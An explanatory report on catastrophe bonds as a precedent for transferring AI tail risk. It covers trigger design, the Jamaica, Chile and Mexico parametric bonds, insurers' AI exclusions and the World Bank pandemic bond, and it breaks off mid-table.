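# Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank pandemic bond as precedents for transferring AI tail risk

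## How a catastrophe bond moves disaster risk to investors

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a disaster defined in the contract happens. In exchange, they earn more interest than a safe bond would pay. The sponsor arranges and pays for the cover, and is usually an insurance company but sometimes a government or an international body. The principal that investors lose goes to a beneficiary, which in most bonds is also the sponsor. Most catastrophe bonds cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters. They date from the 1990s, and investors held $67.6 billion of them by late November 2026, according to the running count on *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, the website of the trade news service Artemis.

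### Why insurers cannot hold every large loss

Insurers pool risks, which works when losses are roughly independent. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of burning down at a cost of $300,000, should expect about 100 fires and $30 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, total claims will be within about $6 million of that figure in 19 years out of 20, so premiums slightly above the expected claims will be enough in nearly every year.

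If all 10,000 houses are instead on one stretch of coast, where a storm with a 1% annual chance would destroy them all, the average bill is still $30 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $3 billion in a year when the storm hits, and selling more policies on the same coast only makes that loss larger.

The general version is short. If each of N policies has a loss with standard deviation σ, and any two losses have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is

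σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

An insurer sells N policies whose losses each have standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two losses is ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy shrinks towards zero as N grows if ρ is zero, but it never falls below σ√ρ if ρ is positive.

The traditional remedy is reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer that covers Florida wind, Japanese earthquakes and European storms can spread its risk because those disasters rarely happen together. But Braun and Kousky (2021) point out in *Catastrophe Bonds*, a Wharton School primer, that this diversification advantage becomes negligible for the rarest and largest losses, and the reinsurer has to back each dollar of exposure with a dollar of capital. That capital belongs to shareholders, who often want a higher return than bond investors would accept for the same risk.

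Hurricane Andrew did $27 billion of damage in 1992, of which insurance covered $15.5 billion, and eight insurers failed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Many large insurers and reinsurers cut their exposure to the coasts, and home insurance prices there rose sharply. Demand for cover remained, and meeting it required new capital. The bond market was the obvious source because it is far larger than the insurance industry. Braun and Kousky date the first catastrophe bonds to the mid-1990s, while the Chicago Fed dates them to 1997.

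### Where the money goes

The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that is licensed to act as an insurer and has no other business, and signs a reinsurance contract with it. The vehicle, not the sponsor, issues the bonds to investors. It puts the proceeds into very safe assets, typically a fund of US Treasury bills or notes from the World Bank. These assets are the collateral and are held in a trust account, where neither side can spend them.

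Each year the sponsor pays the vehicle a premium, which compensates investors for bearing the disaster risk. The vehicle adds the interest earned on the collateral and pays both to investors as the coupon. Because the collateral pays a floating rate, investors bear very little interest-rate risk.

The contract also contains a trigger, the test that determines whether the bond pays the sponsor and how much. If no disaster meets the trigger during the term, which averages three years, the vehicle sells the collateral and returns the principal to investors. If a disaster does meet the trigger, the vehicle gives some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors have no right to recover it.

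The separate vehicle protects each side from the other's bankruptcy. An ordinary reinsurer might be insolvent after a huge disaster, when its customers need it, but a catastrophe bond's full payout is already in the vehicle's account. This protection depends on the quality of the collateral. Lehman Brothers had acted as a counterparty in some major deals, and when it collapsed in 2008, the prices of those bonds collapsed too. Nobody issued a catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009. Afterwards, it became the norm to hold collateral in Treasury money market funds.

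### A $100 million layer

Suppose an insurer wants help with a single hurricane that costs it between $500 million and $600 million. The lower figure is the attachment point, where the bond starts to pay. The upper figure is the exhaustion point, where the principal runs out. The $100 million between them is the layer. If L is the insurer's loss, A the attachment point and E the exhaustion point, then

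payout = 0 if L is below A; L − A if L lies between A and E; E − A if L is above E

There are too few extreme disasters on record to estimate the probability of each case from history alone, so the sponsor hires a modelling firm, which combines a scientific model of the hazard with data on the insured buildings and the policy terms. A real model simulates thousands of possible years, but this example uses only three outcomes. It assumes that the collateral earns 4%, the sponsor pays a 6% premium, and any hurricane strikes at the end of the year, after investors receive the coupon.

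| Year | Chance | Sponsor's loss | Payout to sponsor | Principal left | Investors' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event in the layer | 96.5% | below $500m | $0 | $100m | +$10m |
| Partial loss | 2.5% | $540m | $40m | $60m | −$30m |
| Total loss | 1% | $600m or more | $100m | $0 | −$90m |

The expected loss is the modeled average share of principal that investors lose in a year. Here it is 2.5% of $40 million plus 1% of $100 million, which comes to $2 million, or 2%. The multiple is the premium divided by the expected loss, which is 6% over 2%, or 3. Averaged over all three outcomes, investors earn $4 million a year from the collateral and $6 million in premium, and lose $2 million, for a net gain of $8 million. Over a three-year term, they have about a 90% chance of recovering all their principal.

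Some bonds instead have a binary payout, which gives the sponsor a fixed amount (usually all of the principal) once the loss reaches the attachment point. The same hurricane risk would then have an expected loss of 3.5%, because investors would lose all their principal in the $540 million storm too.

The sponsor pays $6 million a year for cover that pays out $2 million a year on average, but reinsurance could cost more. A reinsurer that set aside $100 million of shareholders' capital for this layer, and whose shareholders wanted an expected return of 12%, would have to charge $10 million. The bond also fixes the sponsor's price for several years, while most reinsurance contracts run for one.

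These round numbers are close to the market's. In the second quarter of 2026, the average new bond paid a premium of 6.63% at a multiple of 2.29, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), which implies an expected loss of about 2.9%. (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds.) Multiples vary widely with the supply of capital. The average was 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023, so a bond with a 2% expected loss would have cost its sponsor nearly 10% a year then and under 5% now. Multiples are also higher for rarer risks. Some 2026 bonds with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10, while the riskiest bond of the second quarter of 2026, with an expected loss of 13.09%, paid 26%, a multiple of about 2.

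American Family Mutual, a US insurer, sponsored a catastrophe bond called Mariah Re in November 2010 to cover thunderstorms and tornadoes. According to the Chicago Fed, the bond had $100 million of principal, a three-year term, a premium of 6.25%, and an attachment point of $825 million in estimated losses across the insurance industry. By 31 October 2011, AIR Worldwide, the modelling firm that did the official count, had counted $836.6 million in losses after that year's tornado season, which meant an $11.6 million loss for investors. Four weeks later, the firm reclassified a Kansas storm from months earlier as "metro" instead of "non-metro", which gave it a higher weight in the formula. This change raised the count to $954.6 million and increased the investors' loss by $88.4 million, to the full $100 million.

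### Four kinds of trigger

A bond with an indemnity trigger pays according to the sponsor's own losses, as ordinary reinsurance does. The payout matches the sponsor's claims, and insurance regulators give the sponsor full credit for the protection. Investors are at a disadvantage because they cannot inspect the sponsor's policies, and an insurer that has already passed on its losses has less reason to choose customers carefully or question claims. Payment is also slow because someone has to settle and verify the claims first. The Chicago Fed found that these bonds took two to three years on average to pay after a disaster.

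With an industry loss trigger, an independent firm estimates the event's total cost to insurers, and the bond pays if that total passes a threshold. Mariah Re used this kind of trigger. No single sponsor can influence the total much, so careless underwriting is not a concern. But a sponsor whose customers live where the storm was worst may lose far more than one would expect from the industry total. This possible gap between the payout and the sponsor's actual loss is called basis risk.

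Modelled loss triggers are a compromise. An independent modeller enters data from the actual event into a model of the sponsor's portfolio to estimate the loss. The bond pays out based on that estimate without waiting for claims, so the payout is only as accurate as the model. Sponsors used this design in the market's early years but had almost abandoned it by 2021, when Braun and Kousky surveyed the field.

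A parametric trigger is based on a physical measurement, such as wind speed at named weather stations or the magnitude of an earthquake, rather than on losses. Readings are available almost immediately, and anyone can check them. Braun and Kousky find this the most transparent and fastest of the designs they compare, but also the one with the most basis risk. According to Chicago Fed figures, bonds with parametric or industry loss triggers took about three months to pay.

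Sponsors have mostly chosen accuracy over speed. Bonds with indemnity triggers raised 81% of the money in the second quarter of 2026, those with industry loss triggers 15% and those with parametric triggers just over 3%, by Artemis' count. The choice depends on what the sponsor needs. An insurer needs a payout that matches its claims and can usually wait for it. Reinsurers cannot know their own losses until their customers report theirs, and they used industry loss triggers for 57% of their bonds between 1997 and 2017. A parametric trigger suits a government that wants relief money in the first weeks after an earthquake and may have no insured losses to measure.

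### The market and its buyers

The catastrophe bond market was small in its first decade. Issuance averaged $1.2 billion a year from 1997 to 2005, and two companies, Swiss Re and USAA, accounted for more than a third of it. Hurricane Katrina then drained reinsurers' capital and pushed up their prices, and issuance reached $7.1 billion in 2007. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria put as much as $1.4 billion of bonds at risk in 2017, the worst stretch investors had seen, yet investors bought $9.4 billion of new bonds in the first half of 2018. The annual record is $25.6 billion, set in 2025. In 2026, issuance passed $20 billion by mid-November, faster than in any earlier year (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*).

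Most buyers are institutions. In 2020 specialist fund managers held almost three-quarters of the outstanding bonds, largely on behalf of pension funds and other institutions, and reinsurers held 11%. Investors buy the bonds for their yield and because hurricane risk is unrelated to the stock market. A pension fund that puts 2% of its assets into catastrophe bonds can lose at most that 2%, and the loss is no more likely to come in a year when its shares have fallen than in any other. The trade can suit both sides because a storm that would cost the fund a small share of its assets could bankrupt a coastal insurer.

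The 2008 crisis was a fair test of catastrophe bonds' low correlation with the wider market, and apart from the Lehman bonds, their prices barely moved. But that low correlation may not always hold. The Chicago Fed gives the example of a very large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, which could cause heavy losses on many catastrophe bonds and in the stock market on the same day.

### Why AI risk has entered the discussion

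Insuring AI risk resembles insuring many houses on one coast, because a single event can cause many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the foundation models (large general-purpose systems that other firms build products on) behind more than 80% of deployments. A serious defect in one of those models could harm thousands of policyholders in unrelated trades at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that this shared dependence is the only clearly new obstacle to insurance. It regards much of the rest as familiar liability or cyber risk in a different form.

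Insurers also have little data on AI losses, whereas hurricane modellers can draw on more than a century of storm records. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists generative AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's mistake, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. An average over that range would be almost useless to an underwriter. The data also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve systems that customers have largely stopped using.

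Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses. Most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default at no extra charge. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard US liability forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. One narrower form excludes only advertising injury, and another excludes only claims over products and completed work.

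Insurers have been quick to take up AI exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states. CSIS cites a finding that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions. These figures count filings and approvals, not policies without AI cover. AIG, for example, has secured the right to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to use it. The wording of the exclusions will also cause disputes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

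The situation resembles Florida's after Hurricane Andrew, and researchers have considered catastrophe bonds for AI losses too. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that society-scale AI incidents might prompt a market in catastrophe bonds. Trout and colleagues include such bonds among the tools for the most extreme AI losses, alongside a mutual insurer for AI developers and government backstops. But after Andrew, insurers still had hurricane policies on their books and wanted to transfer the risk. An insurer that has excluded AI has no AI losses to transfer, so it has no reason to sponsor a bond. The sponsor would have to be someone who still carries the risk, such as an AI developer, one of the few insurers that expressly cover AI, or a government.

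## Parametric triggers for hurricanes and earthquakes

The governments of Jamaica, Chile and Mexico have bought disaster cover through catastrophe bonds issued by the World Bank. These bonds have parametric triggers, which depend on measurements of the storm or earthquake, so the contract has to specify in advance where the disaster must strike, what to measure, whose measurement counts, what payout each reading triggers, and who does the calculation.

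The World Bank also issues its bonds directly rather than through a special purpose vehicle. The issuer is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), its lending arm for middle-income and creditworthy poorer countries, which signs a matching insurance agreement with the government. IBRD uses the investors' money for development projects, so investors bear its credit risk, which is small because it has the highest credit rating. If a disaster meets the trigger, IBRD cancels part or all of its debt to investors and owes the same sum to the government.

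### Jamaica's hurricane trigger

Jamaica's second catastrophe bond dates from May 2024 and provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons. CVF-V20, in *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), a report from a group of climate-vulnerable countries, describes its trigger. A grid divided the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, and each box had its own threshold for central pressure, the air pressure at the centre of the storm. Lower central pressure goes with stronger winds. The bond paid if a storm passed through a box while its central pressure was at or below that box's threshold. The easiest threshold to meet was 950 millibars, according to Artemis, and the other boxes required lower pressures. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 millibars.)

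The minimum payout, for a storm exactly at the pressure threshold, was 30% of the principal, or $45 million. The payout rose linearly to the full $150 million as the pressure fell. Jamaica would have received nothing for a slightly weaker storm on the same track.

The pressure and position readings came from the US National Hurricane Center, which keeps a running "best track" file on each storm. AIR Worldwide, which had also counted the tornado losses for Mariah Re, was the calculation agent, the independent firm that checks the data and declares whether the event meets the trigger. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond* describes the procedure for Jamaica's first bond, from 2021. The government notifies AIR, which calculates the payout from the storm's track and pressure, and the World Bank transfers the money within weeks, without assessing Jamaica's actual losses.

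Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* gives the second bond a modelled 2.34% chance a year of paying anything, or about once in 43 years, and an expected loss of 1.5%. This implies an average payout, if there was one, of about 64% of the principal. Jamaica paid a premium of 7%, or $10.5 million a year, which is about 4.7 times the expected loss.

### Chile's earthquake trigger

An earthquake trigger also needs a depth measurement, because a deep earthquake shakes the surface less than a shallow one of the same magnitude. IBRD's *Publication of the Prospectus and the Prospectus Supplement* contains the full clauses for a $350 million bond that covered Chile from March 2023 to March 2026. Chile paid a premium of 4.75%, or about $16.6 million, a year.

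The covered area was a rectangle between 16 and 44 degrees south and between 68 and 76 degrees west, which includes northern and central Chile and parts of Peru, Bolivia and Argentina. It contained square boxes with sides of one degree or half a degree (roughly 110 or 55 kilometres from north to south). Each box had one or more depth ranges, each with three magnitude thresholds. An earthquake counted if its epicentre, the point on the surface directly above the rupture, was in a box, its depth was in one of that box's ranges, and its magnitude reached the lowest threshold for that range.

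If M is the magnitude, rounded to the nearest tenth, and M1, M2 and M3 are the three thresholds in rising order, then

payout rate = 0 if M is below M1

payout rate = 30% + 40% × (M − M1) / (M2 − M1) if M is at least M1 but below M2

payout rate = 70% + 30% × (M − M2) / (M3 − M2) if M is at least M2 but below M3

payout rate = 100% if M is at least M3

The real thresholds differ from box to box. With invented thresholds of 7.8, 8.2 and 8.6, the bond would have paid as follows:

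| Reported magnitude | Rounded magnitude | Payout rate | Payout to Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.74 | 7.7 | 0% | $0 |
| 7.75 | 7.8 | 30% | $105m |
| 8.00 | 8.0 | 50% | $175m |
| 8.40 | 8.4 | 85% | $297.5m |
| 8.60 | 8.6 | 100% | $350m |

At the lowest threshold, a difference of 0.01 in magnitude can change the payout by $105 million, so the contract has to state clearly whose magnitude figure to round and when.

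The figures came from the US Geological Survey. If it had no usable data on the calculation date, AIR, again the calculation agent, would check for five more business days. It would then try four back-up sources, one a day in a fixed order: the Global CMT project, a German institute, the Swiss seismological service and the University of Chile's seismological centre. If all of these failed, AIR had another 30 business days to find a replacement with no ties to IBRD or Chile. If it found none, the bond would end early, investors would get back the remaining principal, and Chile would receive no payout.

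Chile had to send a notice to start the process. AIR then waited until at least 14 days after the earthquake and used the latest figures available on that date. The wait gave seismologists time to correct their first estimates, but AIR had to ignore any later revision, so a late change like the one in Mariah Re could not have affected the payout. AIR had five business days to issue its report, which bound IBRD and the investors unless someone pointed out an obvious error within three business days. The investors' loss took effect on the next monthly interest date at least five business days away. If Chile gave notice promptly, it could expect its money within about two months, and in some circumstances could ask for faster payment.

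The prospectus also covers cases that could otherwise end in a lawsuit. Foreshocks, main shocks and aftershocks counted as separate earthquakes, so a series of moderate shocks could not add up to a payout. If an earthquake struck just before the bond matured, Chile could delay the maturity by up to three months while AIR finished its work, but new earthquakes during the extension did not count. The prospectus also includes a rule for an epicentre that falls exactly on the line between two boxes.

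### What the bonds have paid

Mexico's bonds paid $50 million after Hurricane Patricia in 2015 and $150 million after an earthquake off its southern coast in September 2017. In March 2020 the country bought another $485 million of cover, described in Artemis' *IBRD / FONDEN 2020*, with $235 million for earthquakes and $125 million each for Atlantic and Pacific storms. The earthquake bonds used boxes, as Chile's did, but paid in steps of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Each storm bond paid 25%, 50% or 100% if a storm's eye crossed a line along the relevant coast with a low enough central pressure. Investors demanded relatively high premiums for the earthquake bonds, and Artemis suggests that Mexico's recent earthquakes and past payouts were the reason.

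Hurricane Otis struck near Acapulco on 25 October 2023 as a category 5 storm, the strongest class. Early reports put its lowest pressure at 923 millibars, and investors expected to lose half of the $125 million Pacific bond. In its final report, published in March 2024, the National Hurricane Center reported a lowest pressure of 922 millibars and 929 at landfall. Market sources put the pressure at about 924 when the storm crossed the trigger line. Mexico received $60 million, slightly less than half of the principal, in April 2024, almost six months after the storm.

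Hurricane Beryl passed just off Jamaica's southern coast in July 2024, two months after the country had renewed its cover. It did damage as far away as the capital, Kingston, but the bond paid nothing. The fund manager Plenum, quoted in Insurance Journal (2024), counted six boxes that the storm crossed, while Artemis reported two, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Both found that the pressure in every box was too high to trigger a payout. Beryl still came very close to triggering one, according to Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond price down slightly*, and some dealers marked the bond down a little, probably in case the National Hurricane Center revised its data.

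The Bretton Woods Project criticized this result in *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024), pointing out that hurricanes had also caused considerable damage in 2021 and 2022 without triggering Jamaica's first bond. It quoted Sara Jane Ahmed and Jwala Rambarran, who had written that the bond's rigidity "protects investors but leaves Jamaica vulnerable to catastrophic risk." George Richardson of the World Bank Treasury replied that "there is a trade-off", because bonds with lower thresholds would pay out more often, which would make them less attractive to investors.

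Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica directly on 28 October 2025 with a central pressure of 892 millibars, far below the 950-millibar threshold. AIR confirmed a full payout nine days later, and the World Bank (2025) announced it on 7 November. Artemis' sources expected Jamaica to have the $150 million by 1 December, about five weeks after landfall. Evans (2026) reported that the government used money from the payout to restore electricity.

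Much of the difference in speed between the two payouts probably came from which version of the storm data each contract required. AIR could use the National Hurricane Center's running track files for Melissa, but it made its calculation for Otis only after the final report, more than four months after the storm.

Melissa did not deter investors. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that 25 investors bought the replacement bond in May 2026, up from 15 in 2024, and that excess demand allowed the World Bank to issue more than it had planned, for a total of $200 million. The expected loss rose to 2.48% while the premium fell to 6.75%, so the multiple dropped from 4.7 to 2.7. Some of that drop reflects lower prices across the market. The two expected losses are also not strictly comparable, since Moody's RMS had replaced AIR as modeller and calculation agent.

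The new bond has a 3.86% chance of making some payout in any given year, or about once every 26 years. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026*, any storm with a central pressure of 900 millibars or lower could trigger a full payout, whichever box it enters.

### Basis risk in numbers

To put numbers on basis risk, suppose that "loss" means a year in which the sponsor suffers damage severe enough to need the money. Basis risk then consists of two conditional probabilities:

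P(no payout | loss), the chance that the bond fails to pay in a year with a severe loss

P(payout | no loss), the chance that the bond pays in a year without one

A hypothetical $100 million bond pays out either in full or not at all. A model simulates 1,000 years of storms, and severe losses occur in 40 of those years. The sponsor can choose a strict trigger or a looser one with higher pressure thresholds.

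| | Strict trigger | Looser trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Severe loss, bond pays | 24 years | 34 years |
| Severe loss, no payout | 16 years | 6 years |
| No severe loss, bond pays | 6 years | 20 years |
| No severe loss, no payout | 954 years | 940 years |
| P(no payout given loss) | 16/40 = 40% | 6/40 = 15% |
| P(payout given no loss) | 6/960 = 0.6% | 20/960 = 2.1% |
| Expected loss to investors | 3.0% a year | 5.4% a year |
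| Premium at a multiple of 3 | $9.0m a year | $16.2m a year |

The looser trigger is much less likely to leave the sponsor unpaid after a severe loss, but it costs $7.2 million more a year. It also pays in 24 more of the simulated years, 14 of them without a severe loss. Payouts without a severe loss are rare under either trigger because most years are calm, but they make up 20% of all payouts under the strict trigger and 37% under the looser one.

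This is the trade-off Richardson described, although the main obstacle may be the cost to the sponsor rather than a lack of willing investors. Investors buy much riskier bonds than Jamaica's when the premium is high enough, as they did in 2026 with a bond that had an expected loss of 13%. With a looser trigger, the sponsor has to pay the extra premium every year, including the years when nothing happens.

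Whether Beryl was a case of basis risk depends on what counts as a severe loss. Jamaica meant its bond to cover only the rarest and worst events. For smaller disasters it has budget reserves and standby loans, then a policy with the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional insurance pool. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection argued that these other sources gave Jamaica enough money after Beryl, according to Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*. On that view, Beryl was too small for the bond. Ahmed and Rambarran's criticism applies better to the decision to buy cover only for the rarest storms than to how the trigger worked.

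But central pressure is only a proxy for damage. A slow storm can cause severe floods without an extreme central pressure, and a storm just outside the grid can still send waves ashore. Chile's bond has a similar gap. Chile bought it partly because of the cost of tsunamis, but the trigger doesn't measure the wave, so an earthquake outside the covered area could flood the Chilean coast without a payout. Even when a bond pays, the amount can be wrong. Jamaica's bond could pay at most $150 million for Melissa, whatever the damage.

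Sponsors can reduce basis risk by making the trigger more detailed. Mexico's 2020 bonds had much smaller earthquake boxes around large population centres than its earlier bonds, so that the payout would depend more closely on how many people were near the earthquake. Sponsors can also buy several kinds of cover. The World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025) reports that after Melissa, CCRIF paid Jamaica $70.8 million under its cyclone policy and $21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rain, which the bond's trigger does not measure.

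### Five qualities of a good trigger

A trigger can match losses fairly well and still be bad, for example if the two sides cannot agree on whether the event has met it. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) examines how to write triggers that release money in an emergency. It suggests that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. The hurricane and earthquake bonds do well on all five criteria, with a few weaknesses.

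Parametric triggers for hurricanes and earthquakes are simple because each payout depends on two or three physical quantities. A Jamaican official could work out the payout by hand from a storm's track, its pressure and the table of thresholds. Each additional box or depth range reduces basis risk by making the trigger match the damage a little better, but it also makes the trigger a little harder to follow. Madhav and colleagues note that the World Bank's pandemic bond drew criticism for a complex trigger.

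Transparency means that the parties, and ideally the public, can see what would trigger a payout. Analysts used public data to work out within days that Beryl had not triggered Jamaica's bond, and the World Bank has published a map of the thresholds for the 2026 bond. Chile's thresholds were in a separate data file that IBRD shared with investors and potential buyers through a password-protected site. This was enough for investors, but a Chilean citizen could not have used the prospectus alone to check whether an earthquake should have triggered a payout.

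A trigger is objective if its result does not depend on anyone's opinion. A pressure reading is much more objective than an official declaration. Madhav and colleagues cite research that found the World Health Organization applied its criteria for international health emergencies inconsistently. They list reliance on subjective triggers as a weakness of two schemes that pay out on such declarations. Chile's bond left only a few matters to AIR's judgement, such as finding a replacement source if all the named ones failed.

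A trigger is verifiable only if someone other than the calculation agent can check the result. For an earthquake in Chile, the prospectus named five separate sources in several countries, each of which could supply the magnitude and location. With an indemnity trigger, the evidence would be in the sponsor's own claims files.

The fifth quality, prior agreement, has a political benefit as well as a legal one. After a disaster, the government wants its money and the investors want to keep theirs, so neither is well placed to write a fair rule. Madhav and colleagues argue that a decision made in advance is faster to carry out and better protected from the pressures of a crisis. A prospectus therefore needs many clauses about details such as rounding, back-up sources and deadlines.

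### Why storms and earthquakes suit such triggers

Good drafting helps, but hurricanes and earthquakes are also unusually easy to write triggers for because governments already measure them for other reasons. The National Hurricane Center tracks storms so that people can evacuate, and the US Geological Survey would record a large earthquake in Chile whether or not a bond existed. The bond's parties get free data from agencies that have no stake in the payout.

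The records are also long, although even a century of storms includes few direct hits on any one island. Modellers supplement these records with knowledge of the physics of storms and earthquakes. For Mexico's April 2024 bonds, AIR used one model for tropical cyclones and another for earthquakes. IBRD's *Prospectus Supplement* (2024) warns investors that the results depend on many assumptions. But without such models, nobody could calculate an expected loss for a once-in-40-years event, and investors would have little basis for a price.

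Finally, neither side can cause the event or hide it. Jamaica's government cannot lower the pressure inside a hurricane or conceal a storm that US forecasters are tracking. It can reduce the damage, for instance with stronger buildings, and a parametric bond preserves its incentive to do so because the payout does not depend on the damage. But under an indemnity trigger, a sponsor that prevents damage also reduces its own payout.

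Chile's bond excluded one way that people could imitate a natural disaster. An earthquake did not count if a government or international agency reported a nuclear explosion within ten kilometres of the epicentre in the hour before the shock.

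## How the World Bank's pandemic bond was built

In March 2014 the government of Guinea reported 49 cases of Ebola, including 29 deaths, to the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*, large sums of foreign aid did not start arriving until October, after cases had grown tenfold in three months. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people, and international assistance came to more than $7 billion.

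In May 2016, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), a fund to pay for the response to large outbreaks in the poorest countries. In *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016), the Bank estimated that the PEF, had it existed, could have released an initial $100 million as early as July 2014. The Bank made this estimate a year before investors bought the bonds, so it may not reflect the final trigger.

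Even on that estimate, the money would have come about four months after Guinea's report. Munich Re, a reinsurer that helped to structure the deal, described the PEF's aim in similar terms, as filling the gap before large-scale relief arrives. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) quotes a 2017 speech in which Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, promised faster payment, saying that "with the first case" of Ebola, "we have a bunch of cash that will go right out". Only the smaller, discretionary part of the PEF could have paid out at the first case.

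### Cash and insurance

The PEF had two pots of money, which the World Bank called windows. The cash window opened in 2018 with €50 million from Germany. A Steering Body, in which only donor governments could vote, decided when to spend the money. It could go to outbreaks of diseases that the insurance did not cover or outbreaks that did not meet the insurance trigger, and it could arrive within days of approval.

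The insurance window was much larger, at up to $425 million, and nobody had discretion over whether it paid. If an outbreak met the trigger, investors lost their money and the PEF received it. The Steering Body then divided it among the affected countries. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the payouts were grants and could finance only the response to an outbreak. A country that bordered an outbreak but had no cases of its own could not use the money to prepare.

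The beneficiaries were the 77 countries eligible for help from the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. They paid nothing for the cover because Japan and Germany financed the premiums. Chile, by contrast, paid for its own earthquake bond and would have received the payout. The PEF's beneficiaries had less reason to study the trigger than a government that pays several million dollars a year for a bond. Madhav and colleagues list closer engagement with beneficiary countries among the lessons for later schemes.

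### $425 million in two classes

The World Bank's lending arm, IBRD, issued the bonds directly, as it did for Jamaica and Chile. It priced them on 28 June 2017, and the cover began in July. The bonds matured on 15 July 2020, with an option to extend them monthly for up to a year. IBRD also signed swaps, in which a counterparty receives a premium and pays if the trigger is met, but does not hand over the principal at the start.

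| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, filoviruses (Ebola and Marburg), Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Modelled chance of a payout in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Risk premium | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The bonds total $320 million, which is the World Bank's figure. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives $325 million in one place, but its figures for the two classes also total $320 million.

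There is similar confusion over the interest. Alloway, among others, adds the 6.9% and 11.5% to LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to each other and the usual benchmark for floating-rate debt at the time. The terms published by the World Bank (2017) show coupons of six-month LIBOR plus 6.5% and plus 11.1%. Euromoney reconciles the two sets of figures: 6.9% and 11.5% were the risk premiums, and they were equivalent to those coupons. The difference of 0.4 points is probably IBRD's own cost of borrowing, which would have been below LIBOR because of its top credit rating. For Class A,

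coupon = (LIBOR − 0.4%) + 6.9% = LIBOR + 6.5%

If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, the premiums came to about $36 million a year, for cover with an expected payout of about $21 million a year. The combined multiple of 1.7 is low even by 2026 standards, partly because the bonds were risky. Class B had about a one in four chance of paying out over its three years, and Class A about one in seven. Michael Bennett, who ran derivatives and structured finance at the World Bank's treasury, told Euromoney that the expected loss was higher than in earlier pandemic deals because the PEF was supposed to intervene during an outbreak. The earlier deals reimbursed life insurers after very large numbers of deaths.

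AIR Worldwide, the firm that modelled the hurricane and earthquake bonds, estimated the probabilities. Its model simulated a million outbreaks, day by day, across 24,000 municipalities. AIR started from records of past epidemics and adjusted for modern travel and local health care, such as the number of doctors per person. Investors had little to check the results against. Bonds that protect life insurers against a jump in death rates had existed since 2003, but no pandemic had ever caused one to pay.

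Investors' orders reached $850 million, twice the amount on offer, and the premium on Class B fell from an initial range of 12.25% to 13% down to 11.5%. Specialist catastrophe bond investors took 62% of the Class A bonds and 35% of Class B. Pension funds were the largest buyers of Class B, the riskier class, with 42%, or about $40 million. Only 26 investors, mostly in Europe, bought the bonds, and six counterparties took the swaps. The swaps widened the market because some catastrophe bond funds could invest only in natural disasters, while some insurers and reinsurers preferred derivatives. The funds that could buy the bonds did so partly for diversification, since most of their other bonds covered American storms and earthquakes.

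### What a coronavirus had to do

Both classes covered coronaviruses, which already included the viruses behind SARS and MERS. Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes how the two classes differed. An outbreak had to meet all of the following conditions at the same time.

| Condition | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in eligible countries | 2,500 | 250 |
| Rolling total of cases | 250 | 250 |
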